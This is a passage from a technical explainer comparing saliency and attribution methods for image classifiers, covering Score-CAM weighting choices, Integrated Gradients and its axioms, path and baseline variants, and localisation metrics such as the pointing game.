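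α_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j).

This is the softmax function again, but it runs across the channels for one class instead of across the classes. It makes the weights sum to one and cancels the reference score, because subtracting the same number r from every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(−r). Masked photographs with logits of 8, 6 and 2 give weights of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002 whether the reference logit is 0, 1 or 100.

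The softmax also makes every weight positive, so a map that lowers the class score below the reference still adds to the heatmap, but with a smaller weight. Most layers used for Score-CAM end in a ReLU, so their activation maps contain no negative values either, and the final ReLU in step 6 has nothing to remove.

The paper is also unclear about which class score goes into the softmax. A comment in the algorithm calls it the logit, but the notation section defines the network's output as probabilities, and the text describes the weights as "post-softmax" without specifying which softmax. The choice strongly affects the weights, as the table shows for three masked photographs with the logits above and probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. It compares three ways to turn these scores into weights, with each set scaled to sum to one.

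| Weights computed from | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, with a softmax across channels | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Probabilities, with a softmax across channels | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Probabilities, used directly | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.06 |

If Score-CAM weights the maps by a softmax over class probabilities, the result is close to a plain average when the layer has hundreds of channels. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their exponentials lie between 1 and 2.72, and no map can have more than 2.72 times the weight of another. Suppose that 10 of VGG16's 512 maps give the class a probability of 0.9 and the other 502 give it 0.05. The ten high-scoring maps together get 4.5% of the weight, compared with 2.0% in a plain average and 26% if the probabilities themselves were the weights. The heatmap mostly shows where the layer is active, and it changes little from one class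 to another.

Logits cause the opposite problem. If 511 maps have equal logits and one map's logit is 5 higher, that map gets 23% of the weight. If its logit is 10 higher, it gets 98%, and the heatmap shows almost nothing but that channel.

### Which version produced the published heatmaps?

One of Wang and colleagues' figures shows a boxer dog and a tiger cat. The heatmap for the cat covered both animals when they used logits as weights, but only the cat when they used "post-softmax" values.

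Suppose a mask over the dog gives "cat" a logit of 6 and a probability of 0.001, while a mask over the cat gives it a logit of 9 and a probability of 0.3. With logits as weights, the cat's map counts only 1.5 times as much as the dog's, so both animals light up, as in the figure. The ratio rises to 300 with probabilities as weights and to about 20 with a softmax across channels applied to the logits, and either would separate the animals. With the softmax applied to the probabilities, the ratio is only 1.35, which would separate them less well than the plain logits did. The figure therefore makes that last version unlikely, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two.

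Li and colleagues reached a different conclusion about how well Score-CAM separates classes. In their example, VGG16 gave a dog 97.12% and a cat 0.68%, and Grad-CAM separated the two better than Score-CAM did. They attribute this to masking, which hardly changes the score of a class that starts so low. This would matter a lot if the weights came from a softmax of the probabilities across channels, which almost erases small differences, but much less if the probabilities themselves were the weights, because then only their ratios would affect the picture. The two papers' conclusions may differ because their experiments used different code. Both papers agree that Score-CAM is better than Grad-CAM at highlighting several objects of the same class, since a map that covers only a second dog, for example, can earn a high score by itself.

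### What the libraries compute

Wang and colleagues' code repository points readers to several libraries that implement Score-CAM, and two of them compute different weights.

TorchCAM, a PyTorch library, subtracts the original photograph's logit from each masked photograph's logit, then applies a softmax across channels (first row of the table). A comment in the code refers to "softmax probabilities", but the code uses the network's raw output, which is the logit for most PyTorch classifiers.

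The library uses the input image as the reference, which is odd because the definition measures the increase over an image without information. When a user, ROOKLO, asked about this, the maintainer replied that the paper names no reference image, so he had used the input image, and that the authors' code later did the same. However, the workshop version of the paper sets the reference input to zero. Under the paper's definition, using the input image could leave an empty heatmap after the ReLU, because masking usually lowers the class score and most differences would therefore be negative. The softmax prevents this because it cancels the subtraction.

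The TensorFlow library tf-keras-vis uses the other approach, shown in the last row of the table. Its *Source code for tf_keras_vis.scorecam* applies a softmax across the classes and uses the class's probability as the weight, with no reference input and no softmax across channels.

Applying softmax to the network's output works as intended only if the network returns logits. Many networks already end in a softmax, and the tf-keras-vis documentation recommends removing it for the library's other methods but not for Score-CAM. Softmax is then applied twice. With 1,000 classes, a masked photograph with a class probability of 1 gets a weight of 0.0027, and one with a probability of 0 gets 0.0010. The ratio between weights is again at most 2.72, and the heatmap moves back towards a plain average. The result is even worse for a network with a single output, because the softmax of a single number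 is always 1 and every map gets the same weight.

A results table that lists "Score-CAM" may therefore refer to any of these calculations, which differ enough to affect a ranking.

No version of Score-CAM gives the heatmap's colours a natural unit. CAM's values average to the logit and Integrated Gradients' values sum to a difference in score, but Score-CAM's values do neither. Software also normally stretches the finished heatmap to fill the colour scale, so the cat with a probability of 0.2% can look as red as the dog with 49.6%.

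### Coarse maps and faded pixels

Score-CAM's heatmaps are limited by the low resolution of the layer it uses. ResNet-50's heatmaps are even coarser than VGG16's because its last activation maps have only 7 × 7 cells, each covering a patch of 32 × 32 pixels. Enlarging a map smooths it but adds no detail. It also places each cell's value over the patch beneath it, although the cell responds to a much larger part of the photograph, so the heatmap can highlight pixels that had no effect on the score.

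Wang and colleagues allow the maps to come from any convolutional layer but prefer the last. An early layer of VGG16 has maps at the full 224 × 224 resolution, but they mostly mark edges and colours. A mask made from an edge map keeps the outlines of everything in the photograph, so the class score is little help in identifying which object mattered. Two Score-CAM heatmaps from different layers of the same network can look quite different, and neither is the correct one.

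The masks also change the photograph in an unnatural way, fading hidden pixels to grey. This is because Wang and colleagues subtract ImageNet's average colour from the photograph before applying the mask, as is usual for these networks, so zero stands for a medium grey, roughly (124, 116, 104) on a scale from 0 to 255. Masking the raw pixel values would fade them to black instead. Either way, the network receives a kind of picture that it never saw in training. The score partly reflects how the network reacts to flat grey areas, and a broad mask has an advantage over a narrow one because it leaves more of the photograph intact.

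Testing one map at a time can also give too little weight to parts that matter only in combination. Suppose a network recognises a dog only when both the head and the body are visible. Masks that show one part alone score close to zero, so both maps get low weights, even though removing either part would make the network miss the dog. Grad-CAM can do better in this case because a small change to either part changes the score. The saturation example favours Score-CAM because either part is enough by itself. Real networks presumably contain both kinds of case.

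### Variants of Score-CAM and Grad-CAM

*Group-CAM* uses fewer masks by combining activation maps. Zhang and colleagues first weight the maps by their gradients, as Grad-CAM does, and then add them up in 32 groups of neighbouring channels. In each sum, they set the lowest 70% of values to zero and rescale the rest to make a mask. This reduces the number of masked photographs from hundreds or thousands to 32, and the time from 2.46 to 0.09 seconds. Using more than 32 groups hardly helped. On a score that combines the insertion and deletion tests, one group reached 50.5, 32 groups 54.2 and 256 groups 54.6.

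Group-CAM also fixes some of the problems above. It fills the hidden parts with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph instead of a flat colour. It subtracts the blurred photograph's score and applies no softmax across channels, so the subtraction has an effect and weights can be negative. It also adds up the same rescaled masks that it tested. However, it depends on gradients again. With a single group and no filtering, it reduces to Grad-CAM, so gradients that vanish through saturation can still remove a feature before any masking.

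*FD-CAM* changes how the scores are measured. Many channels in a layer respond to nearly the same thing, so switching one off may hardly affect the class score. Li and colleagues therefore group each channel with the 5% of channels most similar to it, about 26 of VGG16's 512. They measure how far the score falls when the group is off and how high it is when only the group is on, then average the two numbers. Switching channels inside the network avoids adding grey areas to the photograph, but it can create combinations of activations that no photograph would produce.

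They then combine this average with the Grad-CAM weight. With both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the channels, the final weight is

α_k = g_k · exp(s_k) − 0.5,

where g_k is the gradient part and s_k is the score part. The two parts don't have equal influence. If g_k is below 0.18, the weight is negative even with the highest possible s_k, and if g_k is above 0.5, the weight is positive even with the lowest. The score can change the sign only in between.

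*Integrated Grad-CAM* (Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues, 2021) deals with saturation without masks. It fades the photograph in from a black reference input and computes a heatmap at each step, much as Grad-CAM does, but multiplies the gradients by each activation map's change since the black image. It then averages the heatmaps over all steps. In the saturated dog example, the faint copies are still below the ceiling, so their gradients aren't zero. The method still pools gradients over all cells, as Grad-CAM does, so positive and negative gradients can cancel. With 20 steps, it took 54.8 milliseconds per photograph on ResNet-50, compared with 11.3 for Grad-CAM.

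TorchCAM includes two variants that average Score-CAM's scores over several versions of each mask. SS-CAM makes 35 versions by default by adding random noise to the mask, so VGG16 needs 17,920 masked photographs. The default noise has a standard deviation of 2, twice the full range of the mask. IS-CAM multiplies the mask by ten increasing strengths. The code adds each step to the previous total, so the strengths run from 0.1 to 5.5 rather than stopping at 1, as one would expect. Six of the ten are above 1 and give the most highlighted pixels more contrast than they have in the original photograph.

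*ScoreCAM++*, by Mitra, Sukul and colleagues (2025), changes the rescaling in step 3. Stretching a map to run from 0 to 1 can blur the difference between important and unimportant activations, so the method passes the activations through a steeper function, usually tanh, to separate them.

Other variants are designed to run faster. tf-keras-vis has an option to test only the channels whose activations vary most across the photograph. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) describes several more. Cluster-CAM groups similar maps before masking. gScoreCAM uses gradients to choose which channels to test, which makes it about eight times faster than Score-CAM on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. ReciproCAM masks positions in the activation maps instead of the photograph and is reportedly 148 times as fast as Score-CAM.

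Their August 2026 review covers 57 papers on CAM methods. They still recommend Grad-CAM and its relatives as a quick first check, and they find that gradient-free methods often do better on faithfulness or localisation but need more computation. In their view, no way of choosing the weights guarantees faithfulness, fine detail and low computation together. Much of the newer work has moved from CNNs to transformers, which split an image into patches and have no convolutional channels to weight. The review includes only papers from selected publishers, and it omits both Group-CAM and FD-CAM.

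Eshghi and colleagues also ask researchers to report the layer, the class score, the normalisation and the number of forward and backward passes behind each heatmap. For Score-CAM, a useful description of the normalisation would need to cover both the rescaling of the maps and any softmax across the channels.

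## How does Integrated Gradients divide a class score among pixels?

The values in an Integrated Gradients map are shares of a class score, unlike those in a Score-CAM heatmap. The method gradually changes a reference input into the photograph and adds up each pixel's gradients along the way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes it as still the most widely used method that follows such a path.

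### Adding up gradients along a line

Let x be the photograph, x′ the reference input and F the class score. The images between them are x′ + t(x − x′), with t running from 0 to 1. If the reference is black, t = 0.3 gives the photograph at 30% of its brightness. The share of pixel value i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dt.

The integral is the average slope of the class score with respect to that value along the line. The factor in front is how much the value changes from one end of the line to the other. The method returns one share for each of the photograph's roughly 150,000 values.

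In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) · Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂x_i, with k running from 1 to m.

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the integral, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Recent work still uses similar settings. For example, *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which traces visual concepts back to pixels, uses a black reference and 50 to 300 steps.

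A function with one input shows why Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path instead of using only the gradient at the input. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. Suppose the input is 2 and the reference is 0. The gradient at the input is 0, so the plain gradient assigns x an attribution of 0, even though changing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Along the line from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Integrated Gradients multiplies this average by the distance, 2, to get an attribution of 1, which equals the change in output.

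The sum approximates this value but can be off. If the slope at the corner counts as zero, 20 steps give 0.90 and 300 steps give 0.993. This error is detectable because, by completeness, the shares should add up to F(x) − F(x′), which is 1 here. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this total and using more steps if it is off. However, with 150,000 values, errors in different pixels can cancel, so a correct total doesn't guarantee that each share is accurate.

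### What the axioms require

Sundararajan and colleagues derived the method from properties that they thought any attribution method should have, which they call axioms. They took this route because they doubted that tests with object boxes or removed pixels could separate a bad method from a badly behaved network. The main axioms are:

- *Sensitivity*: if the photograph and the reference differ in one value and have different scores, that value gets a non-zero share.
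- *Dummy*: a value that never affects the score gets a share of zero.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- *Completeness*: Σ IG_i = F(x) − F(x′).
- *Linearity*: the attributions for a·F + b·G are a times those for F plus b times those for G.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping two values never changes the score, and the two are equal in the photograph and equal in the reference, they get equal shares.

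The plain gradient violates sensitivity, as the example with f shows, and so does guided backpropagation. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the score backwards through the network layer by layer, violate implementation invariance because they replace slopes with ratios of finite changes, and the chain rule doesn't hold for those ratios in general.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. As t increases, the class score changes at the rate Σ (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F/∂x_i. Integrating this rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the total change in score, and integrating each pixel's term separately gives that pixel's share.

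The original proof of completeness required only that the score F be continuous and have a gradient at almost every input. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this isn't enough. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient anywhere on the line x₁ = x₂. If the reference is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), the whole path lies on that line, so the attributions are undefined. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for scores that are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that their steepness has a limit, and that have a gradient at almost every point of the path.

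Such ties can occur in a CNN because max-pooling compares neighbouring cells, which may be equal in a flat area of the photograph. Software still returns a number because it picks a slope by convention, but the axioms no longer determine its value.

### Is it the only method with these properties?

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. Integrated Gradients divides it using the slopes along the straight line from the reference to the input. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), x₁ is smaller than x₂ everywhere on this line after the reference, so the slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Integrated Gradients therefore attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁.

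The *Shapley–Shubik* method, from economics, switches the features from their reference values to their input values one at a time and averages over every order. The minimum stays at 0 until both x₁ and x₂ have changed, so whichever changes second gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. Their practical objection is the amount of computation, since a 100 × 100 image with one value per pixel has 10,000 features, and even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

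They nevertheless argued that Integrated Gradients is unique in a narrower sense. A *path method* adds up gradients along a path, straight or curved, from the reference to the input. They claimed that only path methods satisfy dummy, linearity, completeness and implementation invariance, and that the straight path, which Integrated Gradients uses, is the only one that also satisfies symmetry.

The shape of the path can change each input's share a lot. Lerma and Lucas use the score x₁ · x₂ and paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1). With x₁ on the horizontal axis, x₁'s share is the area under the path and x₂'s share is the area above it, within the unit square. A straight line gives each input one half, while the curve x₂ = x₁² gives x₁ one third and x₂ two thirds.

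Later work showed that both claims were wrong as stated. The claim about path methods rests on Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about sharing the costs of a project. In that setting, higher demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, note that class scores can fall as well as rise, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The theorem also covers only *monotone* paths, along which each value moves in only one direction, and averages of such paths.

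Their counterexample again uses x₁ · x₂, now with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). The path goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1), where x₁ gets 1, and down to (1, 0), where x₂ gets −1. The attributions (1, −1) add up to the correct total of 0, and the method satisfies all four axioms. But no average of monotone paths could produce these attributions. The score never falls when either value rises, so a monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) can't give a negative share. The −1 for x₂ is also strange because x₂ is 0 in both the reference and the input.

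The symmetry claim fails for a different reason. Symmetry restricts the path only when two values start equal and end equal, so Lerma and Lucas built paths that are straight in those cases and curved in all others. They intended the paths to be monotone, but their printed formula doesn't always produce monotone ones. For example, on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 3), x₁ dips below zero before it rises. A smaller bend would fix this, so their conclusion stands. They call the example artificial and see no reason to stop using straight lines.

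Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repair the argument by adding axioms. *Non-decreasing positivity* means that if the score never falls as values move from the reference towards the input, no value gets a negative attribution. This rules out the (1, −1) example. *Affine scale invariance* means that changing a value's units, say from 0–1 to 0–255, does not change the attributions if the network changes to match.

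Scale invariance rules out curved paths because it lets us rescale every pixel value to start at 0 and end at 1. Symmetry then forces the values to stay equal along the whole path, so the path is a straight line, and it remains straight when we undo the rescaling.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four sets of conditions, each of which only Integrated Gradients satisfies.

| Methods considered | Conditions |
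|---|---|
| Those that follow one monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All attribution methods with a reference input | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
| All attribution methods with a reference input | Linearity, completeness, dummy, non-decreasing positivity, symmetric monotonicity |
| The same, but only for very smooth (analytic) scores | A fixed rule for dividing products of powers, and a continuity condition |

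*Proportionality* requires each value to get credit in proportion to its size when the score depends only on the sum of the values and the reference is zero. *Symmetric monotonicity* requires that if one score never rises faster with x₁ than another score does with x₂, then x₁ can't get more credit per unit of its change than x₂ does. The rule for products divides credit in proportion to the exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂ with a zero reference, x₁ gets 100 times as much credit as x₂, whereas the Shapley value divides the credit equally.

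These results are sound, but accepting their conclusions requires accepting the added axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality makes more obvious sense for costs than for network inputs, and they doubt that a single best attribution method exists. The user must also choose the reference input, because the axioms don't specify it.

### Choosing the reference input

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with no signal and a class score near zero. A black image usually meets both conditions for object recognition. A low score alone is not enough, because a photograph of a microscope, altered slightly to fool the network, could also score zero for "elephant". If that photograph were the reference, the map would partly describe the microscope.

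A black reference image gives no credit to black pixels in the photograph, because the factor x_i − x′_i is zero for them. Suppose a network recognises a blackbird by its black body and bright beak. A plain black image has no beak and may score near zero, so it passes the check. But the map highlights only the beak and other lighter pixels, even though the network also uses the body. A white reference would give credit to the body but not to white pixels.

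A "black" baseline can also be ambiguous. As with Score-CAM's masks, an input of all zeros is medium grey if the average colour has been subtracted first. Integrated Gradients then gives no attribution to pixels of that grey, but can give some to black ones.

Lundstrom and colleagues describe several alternative references. A TensorFlow tutorial averages the maps from a black and a white reference. Gabriel Erion and colleagues use training photographs as references and average the resulting maps, because plain black or white images are unlike anything the network was trained on. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examines the assumptions behind different references, including blurred and noisy images. Areas that were already smooth get little credit when the reference is a blurred copy of the photograph, because blurring hardly changes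 their pixel values. When maps are averaged over several references, the pixels' shares add up to the photograph's score minus the references' average score.

The choice of reference image can change which parts of an animal Integrated Gradients highlights. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) gives the example of a photograph of a baboon with a pink face and rump. With a greyscale copy as the reference, the method highlighted the pink parts, because the two images differed only in colour. With a black reference, it highlighted the light parts.

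In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) measured the effect by comparing maps with areas that people had marked. Their score, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the probability that a random pixel inside the marked area has a higher value than a random pixel outside it. A random map would score about 0.5. They used a separate network for each dataset.

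| Reference input | ImageNet | Open Images | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Black and white, averaged | 0.667 | 0.572 | 0.824 |
| Two random references, averaged | 0.689 | 0.600 | 0.791 |

The references rank in the opposite order on the two sets of everyday photographs and on the retina scans, so no reference is best for everything. Results also disagree for the same kind of photograph. Using an older Inception network on 9,684 ImageNet images, Xu and colleagues got 0.710 with black, 0.729 with black and white, and 0.709 with four random references. Comparing Integrated Gradients scores from two papers is therefore risky unless both used the same reference.

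### From signed values to a heatmap

Integrated Gradients returns a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, and any of them can be negative. A heatmap needs one number per pixel, so people usually add the three values, add their absolute values, or set negative values to zero before adding. These methods can rank the same pixels differently, as in this example.

| Conversion | Pixel A (+0.04, −0.03, −0.01) | Pixel B (+0.02, +0.01, 0) |
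|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | 0.03 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Negatives set to zero, then summed | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Pixel A looks irrelevant with a plain sum but more important than pixel B with the other two methods. Only the plain sum preserves completeness. Absolute values show every place that affects the score, including those that count against the class, so a bright spot in such a map isn't necessarily evidence for the class.

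The sign of a pixel's attribution can matter a lot. In Sundararajan and colleagues' map for a retina network, the interior of lesions had negative values and the edges had positive ones, which they took to suggest that the network uses the boundary. Taking absolute values would turn each lesion into a solid bright spot, and removing negative values would leave only a ring.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" displays its ImageNet results by summing each pixel's attributions across the colour channels and multiplying the photograph by the sums. The pictures are pleasant to look at because the highlighted object stays recognisable. However, dark pixels look dark whatever their attribution, which compounds the problem that a black reference gives black pixels no attribution.

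### Why the maps look scattered

Integrated Gradients maps are often speckled, with high values on pixels far from the object, because no step in the method gives neighbouring pixels similar values. Extremal perturbations avoid this by using smooth masks, and Score-CAM avoids it by using coarse activation maps.

Kapishnikov and colleagues trace part of the noise to the path. In one of their examples, the class score had almost stopped changing by t = 0.3, but the gradients stayed large until t = 1. This can happen because pixels' effects on the score can cancel out. If one pixel raises the score by 0.02 at some step and another lowers it by 0.02, the score doesn't change, but both pixels receive attribution. Each pixel's contributions would average out if their signs varied randomly from step to step. But in the photograph that Kapishnikov and colleagues examined, the gradients at different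 steps were correlated, so the noise built up.

Checking completeness won't reveal this problem, because the unwanted shares add up to zero. Taking more steps won't remove it, because the build-up is part of the integral, not an error in approximating it.

A simple remedy is *SmoothGrad*, which adds noise to several copies of the photograph and averages their maps. In Kapishnikov and colleagues' tests with an Inception network on ImageNet, it raised the AUC of Integrated Gradients from 0.655 to 0.773, a larger gain than they got from changing the reference or the path alone.

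### Blur IG and Guided IG

*Blur IG*, from Xu and colleagues, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. If L(α) is the photograph at blur level α, the share of pixel value i is

BlurIG_i = ∫ (∂F/∂L_i) · (∂L_i/∂α) dα, from the strongest blur down to zero.

Gaussian blur removes detail without creating new edges or spots. Fading from random noise can create them, and Xu and colleagues blame this for false highlights in a starfish photograph. With Blur IG, the user still has to set the strongest blur, and the blurred copy works as the reference, although they present the method as removing the choice of reference. Whatever survives the blur, such as the overall colour, gets little credit. This may explain their observation that Blur IG tends to emphasise shape while Integrated Gradients emphasises colour.

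The blur path also shows the level of detail at which the network recognises something. Most of the attribution for a steel arch bridge built up between blur widths of 6 and 3 pixels. For a Maltese dog it built up between 3 and 0, presumably because recognising a dog's breed depends on finer detail.

On ImageNet, Blur IG reached an AUC of 0.738, compared with 0.710 for Integrated Gradients with a black reference and 0.742 for Grad-CAM. On 141 retina scans, it scored 0.831 against 0.828, a difference too small to mean much. Xu and colleagues' most convincing evidence is a single example, a carton labelled "eggnog". Blur IG highlighted the packaging label, while Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients highlighted the top. The network called similar containers without the label "water jug", so the label probably mattered.

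In *Guided IG*, Kapishnikov and colleagues use the network's gradients to choose the path. At each step, they consider only the pixel values that haven't reached their final value, and move the 10% with the smallest gradients towards the photograph. This avoids changing a pixel while the score is very sensitive to it. Completeness still holds, but linearity generally doesn't, because the paths for two networks and their sum can all differ. The steps for one photograph also have to run one after another.

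With a black reference and 200 steps, Guided IG raised the AUC on ImageNet from 0.655 to 0.712 for Inception and from 0.669 to 0.711 for ResNet. On the retina scans, the AUC fell from 0.833 to 0.619. Forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 points, which Kapishnikov and colleagues call anchors, raised the retina AUC to 0.863 but lowered the Inception AUC to 0.696. The best number of anchors depends on the task, and a user who has no marked images can't easily tell how many to use.

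Their results also give a reason to be cautious about this kind of score, because a plain edge detector, which ignores the network, reached 0.606 on Open Images, while Integrated Gradients reached 0.557.

The Guided IG paper also tests both methods on closed loops that start at a photograph, pass through random points and return to the photograph. It defines the true attribution as the average over all possible paths, which is zero for a loop. Guided IG's squared error was between a fifth and just over a quarter of Integrated Gradients' error. This suggests that Guided IG is less noisy, but only if one accepts this definition. A path method can correctly give pixels non-zero shares for a loop, because its attributions depend on the route.

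### Newer paths and references

*Spectral IG* adds the photograph's main structure before its details. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between the photograph and a black reference into components. Each component is a pattern across the rows multiplied by a pattern across the columns, and adding all the components to the reference restores the photograph exactly. The path adds the largest components first, with some overlap in timing.

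They compared it with other path methods on ImageNet. The scores below are the insertion score minus the deletion score. These two measures of faithfulness track the class score as important pixels are added or removed, respectively. Higher scores are better.

| Method | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
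| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Spectral IG took 1.21 seconds per image, compared with 1.05 for Integrated Gradients. It also did best in the pointing game, with an average of 0.669 against 0.648 for Blur IG. With ResNet-18, however, Blur IG scored higher on both the pet and the flower photographs. Two methods that use generative models to keep the images along the path realistic did no better than Integrated Gradients on VGG16, with 0.233 and 0.235 against 0.240. Blur IG beats Guided IG throughout this table, but Guided IG did better on ImageNet in Kapishnikov and colleagues' tests, which used other measures and networks.

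Kim and colleagues write that their method "preserves IG's full axiomatic guarantees", but it doesn't preserve symmetry in the original sense. For a four-pixel photograph with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0) and a black reference, adding only the largest component gives rows of roughly (1.17, 0.72) and (0.72, 0.45). The two top pixels therefore take different values on the way, although they end up equal. If the score is their product and the components are added one after another, the two pixels get 0.28 and 0.72 instead of one half each. Kim and colleagues do prove that the map flips or turns with the photograph if flips and quarter turns don't affect the classifier.

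In the same example, the bottom right pixel is black in both the reference and the photograph but grey partway along the path, so it can receive credit. This is a possible advantage, because the black body of a blackbird could then receive credit even with a black reference.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) keeps the straight line and changes the reference. It picks many references along the line between the original reference and the photograph, runs Integrated Gradients from each and averages the results. A point on the line counts only for the references that lie before it, so the average is equivalent to a single integral with a weight:

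PSIG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ G(t) · ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dt,

where G(t) is the share of references located before t. If the references are spread evenly, G(t) = t, and gradients near the photograph count most. The attributions now add up to the photograph's score minus the average score of the references, which is usually less than the full difference.

This weighting partly brings back the problem Integrated Gradients was designed to fix. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with an input of 2 and references spread evenly from 0 to 2, the output rises only in the first half of the path, where the weights are low, so x receives an attribution of only 0.25 instead of 1.

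## How is agreement with an object's location measured?

The AUC scores in the previous section measure how well a map's values separate pixels inside a marked area from those outside it. Papers on extremal perturbations and Score-CAM mostly report four other localisation metrics: the pointing game, the energy-based pointing game (EBPG), mean intersection over union (mIoU) and the Bbox score. All four compare the map with a box or outline of the object, but they use different information in the map. A score of 40% can be near the maximum on one metric and no better than chance on another.

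### The pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. The explanation method produces a map for each class present in a photograph, and the test uses only the map's highest point. This point is a hit if it lies on any object of that class and a miss otherwise. Each class's accuracy is its share of hits, and the final score is the average of these accuracies, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

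The test gives the method the class to look for, so it doesn't matter whether the network predicts that class. The score also doesn't depend on how much of the object the map covers, so a map with one bright pixel on a dog's nose gets a full score.

Zhang and colleagues used boxes for VOC and outlines for COCO, and enlarged both by a margin of 15 pixels to avoid penalizing coarse maps, some of which had only seven cells along their shorter side. The margin makes small objects much easier to hit. In a 224 × 224 image, a 56 × 56 box covers 6% of the image without the margin and 15% with it.

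Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues count a hit only if the point lies inside the original annotation, and they estimate when a map is too coarse for this stricter test. An enlarged map has its peak at the centre of a cell, and a small object can lie between two centres, so that no peak falls inside it. To be safe, the object has to span about two cells in each direction, or four cells in total. That is 8% of the image for ResNet-50's 7 × 7 maps and 2% for VGG16's 14 × 14 maps. In their experiments, adding a map from a finer layer stopped helping when objects covered between 3.3 and 4.5 cells, which fits the estimate.

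The 15-pixel margin nearly removes this problem. Cell centres in a 7 × 7 map of a 224-pixel image are 32 pixels apart, and the margin widens any object at least 2 pixels wide to at least 32 pixels.

If a map's values are random, its highest point is equally likely to be anywhere, so its chance of a hit is the share of the image covered by the object and the margin around it. A uniform map has no single highest point, so its result depends on how the software breaks ties. Always pointing at the centre is a much stronger baseline, because photographers tend to put objects in the middle. It scores 69.6% on VOC and 27.8% on COCO, where objects are smaller.

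For this reason, Zhang and colleagues also report results on a *difficult* subset. It includes an image for a given class only if the objects of that class cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. Pointing at the centre scores 42.4% on the difficult subset of VOC and 19.5% on that of COCO.

### How extremal perturbations did in 2019

To get a highest point from their nearly binary masks, Fong and colleagues summed masks of four sizes and blurred the result. The masks covered 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the image for VOC, and 1.8%, 2.5%, 5% and 10% for COCO because its objects are smaller. The Gaussian blur had a standard deviation of 9% of the image's shorter side, or about 20 pixels in a 224-pixel image. Blurring moves the peak towards the middle of the region that the masks keep most often.

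The four areas are fixed in advance, so this procedure does not search for a\*, the smallest area that preserves the class score. The pointing game therefore tests whether small preservation masks fall on the object, but not whether a\* is correct.

The table gives the scores from their preprint as percentages, first for all photographs and then for the difficult subset. *Excitation backprop*, from Zhang and colleagues, passes the class score backwards through the network along positive weights only. Its *contrastive* version subtracts a second map computed for "not this class". Deconvolution is another modified form of the gradient.

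| Method | VGG16, VOC | VGG16, COCO | ResNet-50, VOC | ResNet-50, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.6 / 42.4 | 27.8 / 19.5 | 69.6 / 42.4 | 27.8 / 19.5 |
| Plain gradient | 76.3 / 56.9 | 37.7 / 31.4 | 72.3 / 56.8 | 35.0 / 29.4 |
| Deconvolution | 67.5 / 44.2 | 30.7 / 23.0 | 68.6 / 44.7 | 30.0 / 21.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.9 / 53.0 | 39.1 / 31.4 | 77.2 / 59.4 | 42.1 / 35.3 |
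| Excitation backprop | 77.1 / 56.6 | 39.8 / 32.8 | 84.4 / 70.8 | 49.6 / 43.9 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 / 66.5 | 49.7 / 44.3 | 90.7 / 82.1 | 58.5 / 53.6 |
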